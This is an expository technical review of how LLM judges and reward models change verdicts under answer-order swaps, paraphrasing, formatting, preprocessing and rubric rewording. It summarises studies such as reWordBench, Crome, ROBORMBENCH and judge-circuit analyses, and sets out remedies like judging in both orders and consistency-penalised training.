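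Order had the largest effect on pairs of Reddit replies. The models had to pick the reply that had changed someone's mind, without seeing the post it answered. Gemma 3 12B chose the persuasive reply 30.2% of the time when it came first and 82.3% when it came second. Pairs with a consistent verdict contribute equally to both figures, so the 52-point gap means that Gemma's verdict reversed on at least 52% of pairs. All five models leaned toward the second reply. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from online debates that the stronger argument tends to come later, but they didn't test this.

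Which comparisons are hard depends on the judge. The rate of changed verdicts was higher on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench for 13 of Norman and colleagues' 17 judges, and the mean was 17.3% compared with 9.9%. The rate was lower on JudgeBench for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched about 96% of its labels. If a judge can tell which solution is correct, two solutions to a difficult maths problem may be easier to compare than two decent essays.

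The direction of the bias is harder to predict than its size. Gemma leaned toward the first answer on questions that people had rated for usefulness, but toward the second on Reddit replies. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that direction can depend on how good the options are. When comparing pairs of résumés, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first candidate in the top quality tier and the second in the three lower tiers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but strongly favoured the second position when comparing summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026). Of the 908 summary comparisons in which order affected its verdict, it picked whichever summary came second in 794 and whichever came first in one. Testers should therefore not subtract the bias they measured on one task from a judge's results on another.

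Adding a third answer can also make verdicts less stable. Shi and colleagues asked four judges to choose the best of three answers, rotating the order so that each answer appeared in each position. GPT-3.5-Turbo picked the same winner in every order for 34% of sets of three, compared with 70% of pairs. GPT-4o's rate fell less, from 76% to 68%. Some drop is expected because three verdicts must agree instead of two.

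### Identical answers are a weak test

One way to look for position bias is to show a judge the same text twice. Soumik (2026), in a different paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges this way on 50 pairs and allowed ties. None favoured either place by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible in all five. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed 12% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 22% on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' tests.

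A judge can reliably call identical answers a tie and still show position bias when the answers differ. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), DeepSeek and Claude judges called every pair of identical plain answers a tie in both orders, yet they had shown the largest order effects when only one of the two answers had citations. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Its DeepSeek and Qwen judges called a tie at least 95% of the time when they compared a reference answer with itself, but on pairs of different answers, both favored the answer shown second by an average of 0.33 points on a scale from −2 to 2. This is probably because a tie is the obvious verdict for identical texts, so a judge that recognizes them as identical doesn't have to weigh close alternatives. A useful test of position bias therefore needs answers that differ.

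### Judging in both orders

The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, keep the verdict if the same answer wins twice, and call a disagreement a tie. This doubles the number of calls, but it prevents a consistent preference for one position from favouring one system, since a judge that always picked the first answer would produce only ties. Shi and colleagues point out, however, that the judge remains as biased as before.

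In the margin model, the rule declares a tie whenever the quality gap is smaller than the position bonus, even if the judge has a slight preference. The results don't distinguish these ties from ones where the judge found the answers equally good both times. Under the rule, GPT-5.4 would keep 89% of its verdicts on MT-Bench. On Mazur's stories, it would keep a winner for only 34% of the pairs where it had chosen one in both orders. The rule thus discards the most verdicts on close pairs, which are often the ones a tester most wants to separate. Dropping inconsistent pairs instead of calling them ties is worse in one respect, because it leaves mostly easy comparisons.

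Soumik tried the rule on 400 MT-Bench pairs. Agreement with human labels rose by 4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gain was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Some of the gain may come from calling more ties, since the human labels also include ties. Combining the rule with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, but that test doesn't show how much of the gain came from swapping and how much from the new prompt. On a benchmark where one answer is always clearly better, every tie the rule creates counts as an error.

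If the aim is only to estimate how often one system beats another, a tester can show each pair once in a random order. A pair whose verdict depends on position is then equally likely to go to either system, which on average gives the same result as counting it as half a win for each. This takes half as many calls as judging every pair in both orders, but the estimate is noisier, individual verdicts remain unreliable, and the tester can't measure how often verdicts reverse.

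Graded verdicts can recover some of what the tie rule discards. *The Format is the Filter* has judges compare a candidate answer with a fixed reference, from +2 if the answer in first place is much better to −2 if the one in second place is. Let q be the judge's preference for the candidate and b its preference for the first place. The verdict is v₁ = q + b when the candidate comes first and v₂ = −q + b when it comes second, so

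q = (v₁ − v₂)/2 and b = (v₁ + v₂)/2.

Suppose a judge gives +2 when the candidate comes first and +1 when the reference does. The answer shown first wins both times, so the standard rule records a tie, but q is 0.5 in the candidate's favour. The calculation assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, and it can be wrong near either end, where scores can't move any further.

More runs can also settle some disagreements between the two orders. Vardasbi and colleagues ran each pair 12 times in each order and found that, for at least 93% of pairs in every test, one of the orders gave the same verdict all 12 times. They suggest that in this order the judge's preferred answer is in its preferred position. If the other order gives mixed verdicts, the answer that won every time in the stable order wins the overall majority. Their method therefore runs each pair in both orders and repeats it only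 while the answers are tied. It averaged between 3.1 and 9.4 calls per pair, compared with 24 for the full schedule, and was about as accurate. Both were more accurate than running each order once. But if a judge always picks the same position, the answers stay tied however many times it runs.

*DIAL* estimates each judge's order effect within the model that ranks the answers, instead of correcting verdicts one at a time. This can keep information that the tie rule discards. However, a single order effect per judge can only correct a bias that mostly favors one position. For the model that Vardasbi and colleagues found to favor each position on about 30% of pairs, the estimated effect would be close to zero, so the correction would change almost nothing.

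## Can reformatting or preprocessing change which output scores higher?

Reformatting an answer can change which output scores higher, and so can the processing done by evaluation software, such as splitting text into words, resizing images or extracting a verdict from a judge's reply. Unlike swapping the order of two answers, reformatting changes the text itself, for instance by adding spaces, rewording a sentence or putting the final answer in a box, but it shouldn't make the worse answer the better one.

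### Rewriting a benchmark in 28 ways

In *reWordBench*, a project from Meta and MIT, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench's pairs of chosen and rejected answers and tested ten leading reward models on the altered pairs. Seven of the models score each answer separately, and the other three are language models that are given both answers and pick one. For those three, Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two possible labels instead of sampling a reply, so noise between runs should matter little for any of the ten.

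Let x be the question, y₁ the chosen answer, y₂ the rejected one and R the model's score, with a prime marking the altered text. A robust model should satisfy

R(x, y₁) > R(x, y₂) exactly when R(x′, y₁′) > R(x′, y₂′).

The test concerns the order of the scores, not their size, because few changes are perfectly neutral. Putting quotation marks around an answer may make it slightly worse, but putting them around both answers shouldn't change which one is better.

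In one item, the prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The chosen answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the rejected answer lists sharks, whales and dolphins, which is one too many. Paraphrasing changes "live in the ocean" to "inhabit the sea" and the chosen answer to "Shark and dolphin". The rejected answer still lists three animals, so the chosen answer should still win. With typing errors, the chosen answer becomes "Dolphin anw shark", and after conversion to speech and back it becomes "Dolphin in Shark".

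The table shows how often the chosen answer scored higher, before and after five of the changes, for six of the models. The starting figures differ within a row because each change applies to a different set of items.

| Reward model | Spaces around punctuation | Typing errors | Paraphrase | To speech and back | Maths formats exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 92 → 91% | 91 → 87% | 91 → 75% | 91 → 77% | 95 → 73% |
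| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 88 → 86% | 85 → 84% | 85 → 73% | 85 → 72% | 98 → 91% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 71 → 69% | 75 → 81% | 75 → 65% | 75 → 72% | 55 → 53% |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 89 → 89% | 88 → 82% | 88 → 80% | 88 → 75% | 94 → 95% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 85 → 82% | 83 → 66% | 83 → 68% | 83 → 71% | 91 → 71% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 93 → 92% | 92 → 90% | 92 → 82% | 92 → 82% | 97 → 83% |

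Extra spaces lowered accuracy by no more than about 2 points for any of the ten models. Simulated typing errors, which replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key in 30% of words, had effects ranging from a 17-point fall to a 6-point rise. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points for the models in the table. One of the largest falls came when Wu and colleagues replaced some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e". Accuracy fell from 90% to 59% for the first model in the table and from 88% to 53% for internlm2. The two letters look the same on screen but have different codes, so the model receives different input.

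Some of these changes may alter the meaning. "Dolphin in Shark" arguably no longer names two species, although Wu and colleagues kept only speech conversions that an automatic measure rated as similar to the original. Paraphrases are probably safer. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports a hand check of 40 answers paraphrased by GPT-4.1, of which 39 kept their meaning. At that rate, about one pair in twenty would contain an altered answer, and not all of those verdicts would reverse. If the Llama model that Wu and colleagues used was about as reliable, bad paraphrases probably explain only part of the fall.

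Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, measured how much such changes reduce a model's confidence in the better answer, defined as σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function from the margin model. They tested 26 reward models on chat questions. Extra spaces in the question significantly lowered average confidence in 3 models, and typing errors in the question did so in 11. Among changes to the answers, Markdown formatting lowered it in 9 models, synonyms in 20 and translation in 22. Lower confidence means a smaller margin, but these counts don't measure how often verdicts reversed.

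### When only the correct answer has a box

Zang and colleagues found that reward models were much steadier on maths and code than on chat. The table's maths column still shows some large falls, probably because of how Wu and colleagues made the change. In RewardBench's maths items, the chosen solution always uses a typesetting command to box its final answer, and the rejected solution always puts its final answer under a heading that reads "Answer". Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning or final answers. Accuracy fell for nine of the ten models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell the most, from just above 95% to 73%. Rewards for the correct solutions fell and rewards for the wrong ones rose.

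In the margin model, a bonus f for having a box works like the position bonus. The exchange moves the bonus from the correct solution to the wrong one, which changes the difference between their scores by 2f. If both solutions had boxes, f would cancel out.

The original 95% therefore overstates the model's accuracy, because the format always helped the correct solution. If a coin toss decided which solution got the box, the expected accuracy would be about 84%, halfway between the two figures. A model's score on a fixed benchmark can include this kind of advantage unnoticed. The advantage also differs between models. The most accurate of the seven models that score answers separately lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations.

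### Why a fall in accuracy understates reversals

Accuracy before and after a change doesn't give the reversal rate. Let r be the share of pairs on which the verdict goes from right to wrong, and w the share on which it goes from wrong to right. Then

fall in accuracy = r − w, and reversal rate = r + w.

The reversal rate equals the fall in accuracy plus 2w, where w is the share of verdicts that change from wrong to right. If 15% of verdicts change from right to wrong and 10% change from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 5 points, but 25% of verdicts reverse.

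When Wu and colleagues added typing errors, QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 75% to 81%, so at least 6% of its verdicts must have changed from wrong to right. The errors presumably didn't make the model better at judging quality, but they may have disrupted some feature of the text that had been misleading it. The accuracies alone can't confirm this.

The accuracy figures set limits on the reversal rate. If accuracy is A before the change and B after it, the rate is at least the difference between A and B. Each reversed pair has one right and one wrong verdict, so the rate can't exceed A + B or 2 − A − B, whichever is smaller. For the Skywork model on maths, these limits are about 22% and 32%. For QRM with typing errors, they are 6% and 44%. On maths, QRM's accuracy went from 55% to 53%, so its reversal rate could be anywhere from 2% to 92%.

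A fall in accuracy is a fairly good guide to the reversal rate for a model that starts near 100%, because few of its verdicts can change from wrong to right, but it is a poor guide for a model that starts near 50%. Measuring the reversal rate itself requires comparing the verdicts pair by pair.

### Training a model to score paraphrases alike

Wu and colleagues also tried to remove the problem in training. They started with human scores for answers in open-ended conversations, and had a language model paraphrase each answer. They then trained a reward model to minimize the average of

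(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²,

where s is the human score, y′ is the paraphrase and α sets how much the second term counts. The first term penalizes scores that differ from the human's, and the second penalizes different scores for the same answer in different words. On its own, the second term would be satisfied by a model that gave every answer the same score. With α at 10, the value they used, a one-point gap between an answer and its paraphrase costs ten times as much as a one-point error on the human score.

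On Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench with subtle differences between answers, the transformations lowered the standard model's accuracy by an average of 16.6 points and the new model's by 8.7. Part of this improvement comes from a lower starting point, since the new model scored 66.4% on the original items, 4.2 points below the standard model's 70.6%. On the altered items it scored 57.7%, 3.6 points above the standard model's 54.1%. Wu and colleagues regard the altered items as the better guide to quality, because reward models may have overfitted to the original benchmark.

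That argument doesn't apply to safety items. There the drop in accuracy shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but the new model was less accurate on both the original items (78.9% against 84.6%) and the altered ones (73.1% against 75.3%). Wu and colleagues suggest that the lack of safety examples in the training data may be the cause. On ordinary chat and reasoning, as on Chat Hard, the new model was more accurate on altered items and slightly less accurate on originals.

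The training also helped with types of changes that it didn't include. On Chat Hard, the average fall shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points across changes other than paraphrasing, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 for paraphrasing. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same human score, without the penalty, reduced the overall fall to 12.9 points, so the extra data accounts for part of the gain and the penalty for the rest. The new model also chose better outputs when Wu and colleagues used it to improve a language model.

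Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, see two weaknesses in training on paraphrases. Rewording an answer can change its quality by accident, and paraphrases cover only some of the ways in which real answers differ. Their method, Crome, takes two answers to one question, pairs them with an unrelated question and labels the result a tie, since neither answer is any use. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the training penalty for a tie is

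−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The loss is smallest when the two scores are equal (Δ = 0), where it is 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. To keep the reward model sensitive to real quality, training also uses pairs in which a language model has improved or damaged one property of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

Crome raised accuracy on both the original and the altered items. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it averaged 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for standard training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier robust training method. Wu and colleagues' benchmark wasn't public, so Srivastava and colleagues reconstructed it with advice from Wu and colleagues. Crome did best on 21 of the 23 transformations they included. But it still lost 19.8% of its original accuracy on altered items, only slightly less than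 RRM's 21.5%, so much of its lead on altered text comes from being more accurate to begin with.

### Robots and reworded goals

Similar problems affect models that score videos. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models recordings of robots at work and asked them to rate progress toward a written goal from 1 to 5. They kept each video fixed and reworded the goal, for example from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". Three language models checked every rewording, and the researchers discarded any that at least one model flagged as changing the meaning. This left 21,673 paraphrases for 2,390 recordings.

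A video counted as a contradiction when it scored 1 or 2 under one wording and 4 or 5 under another. With the most extensive rewordings, which turned instructions into descriptions of the finished state or the reverse, this happened for 60.7% of videos with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 16.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are high partly because each video had about nine wordings on average, and one odd score is enough for a contradiction. Individual paraphrases reversed the verdict given under the original wording 26.4% of the time with Gemini and 4.7% with Claude. Some of these reversals may be noise.

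Jeung and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model with a penalty on the variance of its scores across paraphrases of the same goal. With two paraphrases, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the scores, so this extends Wu and colleagues' penalty to larger sets. Contradictions fell from 20.0% to 5.7% of videos under the most extensive rewordings, and the average error against human ratings fell from 1.02 points to 0.37.

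The gain probably isn't all due to the penalty. The comparison appears to be with the general-purpose Qwen model, which had no training on rated robot videos. RoboReward-4B, an existing reward model of about the same size, did have such training, and it gave contradictory outputs on 8.6% of videos and had an average error of 0.46. Training the same Qwen model on the same videos with and without the penalty would show how much the penalty adds.

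### What older metrics show about preprocessing

Researchers had similar problems long before they used language models as judges. BLEU, for many years the dominant automatic score for machine translation, counts how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human reference. The count depends on tokenization, the rule for splitting text into units, which can treat "rich-text" as one unit or two.

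Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one translation system's output using several common tokenization rules. The scores differed by about 1 point on average, and by 1.8 points for German to English, which is more than many papers report as an improvement. No fixed correction can account for these differences, because their direction varies by language pair. Compared with one widely used tokenizer, the official rule of the field's annual conference raised the German-to-English score from 31.2 to 33.0 but lowered the English-to-Russian score from 33.3 to 32.0. Because Post tested only one system, the study doesn't show whether tokenization would change the order of systems.

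Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, give an example where preprocessing could change which system scores higher. In a 2020 Japanese-to-English translation contest, NiuTrans scored 26.6 and a system from Tohoku University and its partners scored 25.5. The same Tohoku output scored 27.8 under different tokenization and punctuation rules, so anyone who compared that score with NiuTrans's published 26.6 would put Tohoku first. Human evaluators did rank Tohoku first, but the faulty comparison would have given the right order only by luck. The order reverses because the rules changed for only one system, and the example doesn't show that it would reverse if they changed for both. The mistake is easy to make, though, since nearly 40% of the translation papers they examined from 2019 and 2020 compared their results with scores copied from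 earlier papers.

Image generation has a similar problem with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. A neural network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the mean and spread of those features in the two sets. With a single feature, it would be

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two means and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations. Lower is better.

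The network accepts images of only one size, so the software has to resize them first. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that two common FID programs shrank images without blurring them enough first. This left jagged artefacts, which differed between the programs and changed the features. Saving images as JPEG files also shifts the score. If the real images are JPEGs, compressing the generated images can improve FID, because both sets then have similar compression marks. These score changes would reverse the order of two image generators if the software treated their images differently and the effect was larger than the gap between their scores.

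The order of language models on a public leaderboard changed with the program used to score them. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a 2023 post from Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, compares three programs for scoring MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. The original program checks which of the letters A to D the model considers most probable. HELM, from Stanford, has the model generate an answer and checks whether it is the right letter. The Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the full answers, including their text. The programs' prompts also differed slightly.

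| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

LLaMA-65B came first with two of the programs, but Falcon-40B came first with the Harness, which the leaderboard used. Falcon also moved ahead of LLaMA-30B. All the models in the table scored lower with the Harness, but the LLaMA models' scores fell far more than Falcon's. The three programs arguably measure different skills, since picking a letter is a different task from giving the full answer the highest probability. The Hugging Face post doesn't identify any of them as correct. EleutherAI later changed the Harness to match the original program.

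### Extracting answers and verdicts

The software that extracts a model's final answer can also affect which model scores higher. On a later version of the same leaderboard, the program for grading maths looked for a fixed closing phrase, which ended with "I hope it is correct." In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a user, ChuckMcSneed, asked why that model's maths score was so low, and the leaderboard's staff replied that the program didn't count correct answers without the phrase. Such a rule is a poor test of mathematics, though it can be defended as a test of following instructions because the prompt included examples of the format.

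Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports the results of replacing the program and regrading all 3,751 models. The new program recognised more answer formats and more equivalent forms, such as 1/3 and 0.333333. The average model gained 61 correct answers out of 1,324. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, largely because they put their answers in boxes that the old program couldn't read. (The same kind of box had helped solutions with most of Wu and colleagues' reward models.) The top 20 in maths changed almost completely. Some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, although its top four stayed the same.

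With a language-model judge, software also has to find the verdict in the judge's reply. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) points out that a reply without a readable verdict gives the rest of the system no usable reward. In many of these failures, the judge had called a tie, hedged between the answers or stated that it didn't know enough to decide. Unreadable verdicts are therefore probably concentrated on close or difficult comparisons.

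How the software handles unreadable verdicts can change the overall winner. Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 questions and gives 80 readable verdicts, 44 for X and 36 for Y. X wins with 55% if the software drops the other 20, and with 54% if it counts them as ties worth half a win each. But if it gives every unreadable verdict to the second answer, and Y always comes second, Y wins by 56 to 44. A tester who then swapped the answers would find what looks like position bias, even though the judge favored neither answer on those questions.

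*ConsistRM* (2026) trains a judge, without human labels, to give consistent verdicts and critiques, and rewards them only if the reply follows the required format. This should leave fewer verdicts unreadable, but unless the format allows ties, it may also train the judge to name a winner when it has no clear preference.

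## Does a judge contradict itself when asked for its verdict in another form?

Even when software reads a judge's reply correctly, the verdict can depend on the form of reply the prompt requests. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. The model read two sentences describing a boy jumping into a lake. When asked to rate their similarity from 1 to 5, it gave 3. When asked whether they were similar, it answered "No".

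### Contradiction or cut-off?

The answers 3 and "No" conflict only if a 3 counts as similar, and neither prompt specifies whether it does. If the model answers "Yes" only to pairs it would rate 4 or 5, the two answers agree. Feldhus and colleagues took their similar pairs from those that people had rated at least 4, so the model may simply have underrated the similarity both times.

It takes at least two items to show that a judge's ratings and labels contradict each other, because some cut-off will fit any rating and label for a single item. Suppose the judge rates pair A at 4 and pair B at 2, but calls B similar and A not similar. No cut-off allows this, since any cut-off low enough to include B also includes A. A tester who assumes a cut-off of 3 for every judge will count some differences in cut-off as contradictions. It is better to estimate each judge's cut-off from many items and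 count only the conflicts that remain.

Cut-offs are likely to differ because judges use the same scale differently. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes one judge that uses all five ratings and another that uses only 3, 4 and 5, so a 3 is the middle rating from the first judge and the lowest from the second. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), two judges gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10, so a cut-off at the midpoint would let most of them pass. The range of the scale also affects agreement with human scores, which *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found to be closest on a scale from 0 to 5.

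Formats also differ in how well they separate answers. *The Format is the Filter* had three judges score 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts in several formats. With accept or reject, answers tied for the best score on 77 to 78% of prompts. With scores from 0 to 100, they still tied on 40 to 47%, because the judges mostly gave multiples of five. On this scale, two random answers received the same score 10 to 14% of the time, as often as if the judges had used only 7 to 10 different scores, each equally often.

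Such ties can look like disagreement between formats. The study used one judge's scores to pick the best answer to each prompt and then kept the top 10% of those answers. On average, any two formats shared only 2% of the answers that either had selected, compared with about 1% if prompts and answers were chosen at random. But with a yes/no format, the judge accepts far more answers than the top 10% can hold, so the selection among them is random and the low overlap doesn't show that the judge contradicted itself.

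### Tracing a judgment inside the model

Feldhus and colleagues looked for the source of format effects inside five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each position. These components output numbers called activations. A connection runs from one component's output to a later component's input, and a circuit is a small set of connections that accounts for a particular behaviour.

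The study began with pairs of prompts that had the same wording and length but contained cases with opposite human labels, such as a similar and a dissimilar pair of sentences. The five tasks covered grammar (CoLA), whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), similarity (STS-B), the tone of reviews (Yelp) and the quality of answers (RewardBench). Each task had a rating version and a classification version.

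For the rating version, the researchers measured the expected rating,

E = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 5 × P(5),

where P(r) is the probability the model gives to rating r. A model that puts 60% on 3 and 40% on 4 has an expected rating of 3.4, although its most likely answer is 3. They then estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference in expected rating between the two prompts. The estimate multiplies the change in the sender's activations by the sensitivity of the expected rating to the receiver's input.

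Next they checked whether the highest-scoring connections were enough to carry the judgment. They ran the model on one prompt of a pair, restored the activity of the top k connections from the other prompt, and calculated

share recovered = (E_k − E_start) / (E_target − E_start).

If the two prompts have expected ratings of 1.8 and 4.6, and restoring the connections raises the first to 4.3, the connections recover 2.5 points of the 2.8-point gap, or 89%. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the signal. By comparison, Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections on the grammar task. The four exceptions were Gemma-3-12B on RewardBench and Yelp, and Llama-3.1-8B on MultiNLI and Yelp.

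Feldhus and colleagues call the connections shared by the rating and classification circuits the Latent Evaluator. They call the connections found in only one circuit that circuit's Task Formatters. They think these turn a shared judgment into a number or a label. Both terms are defined only by overlap, so the names don't establish what the connections do.

Removal experiments give some evidence for the names. Removing the Latent Evaluator's connections step by step made the models' ratings collapse. Silencing all its components also hurt performance on tests of general knowledge, but in four of the models it usually did less harm than silencing an equal number of random components. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, which gave the lake example. Its score on clinical knowledge fell from 79% to 18%, but only to 56% when random components were silenced, so the shared part evidently does more than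 judge in that model.

### Moving a judgment between formats

If the Latent Evaluator's judgment doesn't depend on format, its activity during a rating prompt should produce the same judgment when inserted into a classification prompt. Feldhus and colleagues recorded this activity while a model rated a clearly positive case. They then gave the model a classification prompt about a negative case and replaced the activity in the same components with the recorded activity. The table shows how often the verdict changed to the positive label.

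| Model | RewardBench | STS-B | MultiNLI | CoLA | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 100%* | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.2%* | – | 4.2% | 25.0%* | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.7%* | 50.0% | 3.7% | 14.9% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.2% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 91.7%* | 31.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.3%* | 96.8% | 0.7% | 0% | 1.1% |

(Asterisks mark results from 26 pairs or fewer.)

Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict in at least 99% of pairs on MultiNLI, STS-B and RewardBench. It always replied with a label and never with a "5", so the inserted activity carried a judgment rather than a ready-made rating. But on MultiNLI, the other four models changed their verdicts in fewer than 5% of pairs.

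Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the Task Formatters. MultiNLI has three labels, so a general positive signal may not lift any one of them above the others. The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B succeeded with the same three labels and Gemma-3-27B failed on yes/no tasks such as CoLA. The researchers suggest that some formatters are more selective, but concede that a failed transfer could also mean that the Latent Evaluator's activity is specific to a format.

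In another test, Feldhus and colleagues took the average difference in activations between positive and negative cases on one task and added it to the model's activations on another. Adding the difference from grammar ratings raised the average MultiNLI rating to 4.9 or more in four of the five models. Adding the difference from yes/no similarity prompts had much less effect on similarity ratings, raising them by at most 0.4 points and clearly lowering them in two models. They conclude that the signal cannot get past the formatter, but the result would be just as likely if the two formats encoded the judgment differently.

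The evidence thus supports the account well for Qwen2.5-7B but only partly for the others. All five models are fairly small, and they answered without writing out any reasoning. The transfer test also used clear-cut cases, while conflicts like the lake example probably arise near a cut-off. If a model applied a different cut-off for each format to one shared judgment, it would produce the lake example without any fault in the formatters. The transfer test would be more informative on items whose ratings and labels conflict.

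If format-specific parts do lose information, a simple remedy is to use the expected rating instead of the most likely one. The expected rating correlated better with human labels in 14 of the 15 comparisons that Feldhus and colleagues report, and it beat their own reading of the Latent Evaluator in 13.

### When the activations predict better than the verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, asked whether a judge that gives a wrong verdict still holds the information needed for the right one. They tested 50 open models on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges matched human labels 45.6% of the time, averaged over both answer orders. A probe, a small classifier trained on human labels to predict preferences from a judge's activations, matched them 84.6% of the time.

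Much of that gap comes from a shortcut, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9% on these pairs. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. On JudgeBench, however, where the better answer is the correct one, the probe scored 54.8%, about the same as the verdicts' 54.5%. The probe also gave no advantage on two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, so it offers little support for the idea that judges hold a better judgment than the scores they give on such tasks.

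A probe can also find information that the judge never used. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore separate three claims: that activations contain the preference, that changing activations changes the verdict, and that the judge relied on that information. They establish the first two but not the third. In 41 judges, changes to activations first altered verdicts about 58% of the way through the layers, and they could locate and switch off pathways that carried position and length bias. These interventions give more direct evidence about the cause of a reversal than a probe's accuracy does. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) similarly describes judge biases as patterns in activations that can be used to detect and control the biases.

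### Turning the scale round

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed a rubric's numbers but not its meaning by reversing the usual scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. Each score s was then converted back to 6 − s. A judge that follows the descriptions should end up with the same score as on the usual scale, while one that ignores them and repeats its usual number will match only when that number is 3.

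Gemma-4-31B gave the same score to 97.7% of summaries when it judged them again on the same scale, but to only 80.8% when the scale was reversed and the scores were converted back. On a ten-point scale for chat answers, the figures were 95.6% and 62.3%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement fell in 34 of 35 combinations, and by more than 2 percentage points in 30. The judges were mostly following the descriptions, since agreement would otherwise have been much lower. Any change of score counts as a disagreement, so many of the differences may be a single point.

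Accounting for the noise in repeated scores changes the comparison between judges. GPT-5.4 matched its converted score on 81.9% of summaries, almost the same as Gemma, but its repeated scores matched on only 86.2%. Relative to repeated scoring, reversing the scale lowered agreement by about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 17 for Gemma. As with changes of wording, though, subtracting agreement rates can make a noisy judge look less sensitive than it is.

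Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from both directions, which requires running the judge twice. On RewardBench, this raised the accuracy of the four open judges by 2.5 to 3.3 points. Some of the gain probably comes from breaking ties, because averages allow half points.

### The same rule as a negative

In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) kept the scale fixed and changed the grammar of the rule. They tested 12 criteria for counselling conversations, such as whether the counsellor ends with a summary. They wrote each criterion as two pairs of equivalent rules: an affirmative version and a negated one, and a conditional version and one with an exception. Judges could answer "met", "violated" or "not applicable".

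Six low-cost models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google changed their verdicts between equivalent versions in 11 to 15% of cases, depending on the type of pair and whether the rubric was in Korean or English. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so some of these changes are noise. On cases written for the test, the rate with Korean rubrics ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. The larger Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned before answering, changed 3.5% of its verdicts between affirmative and negated rules in Korean and none in English.

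A judge can read the evidence correctly and still give the wrong verdict. In one case, the Korean rule required that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 noted that the counsellor had summarized, but marked the rule as violated. It gave the right verdict for the affirmative version and for both English versions. The model seems to have misapplied the double negative, and someone who checked only its description of the evidence would miss the error.

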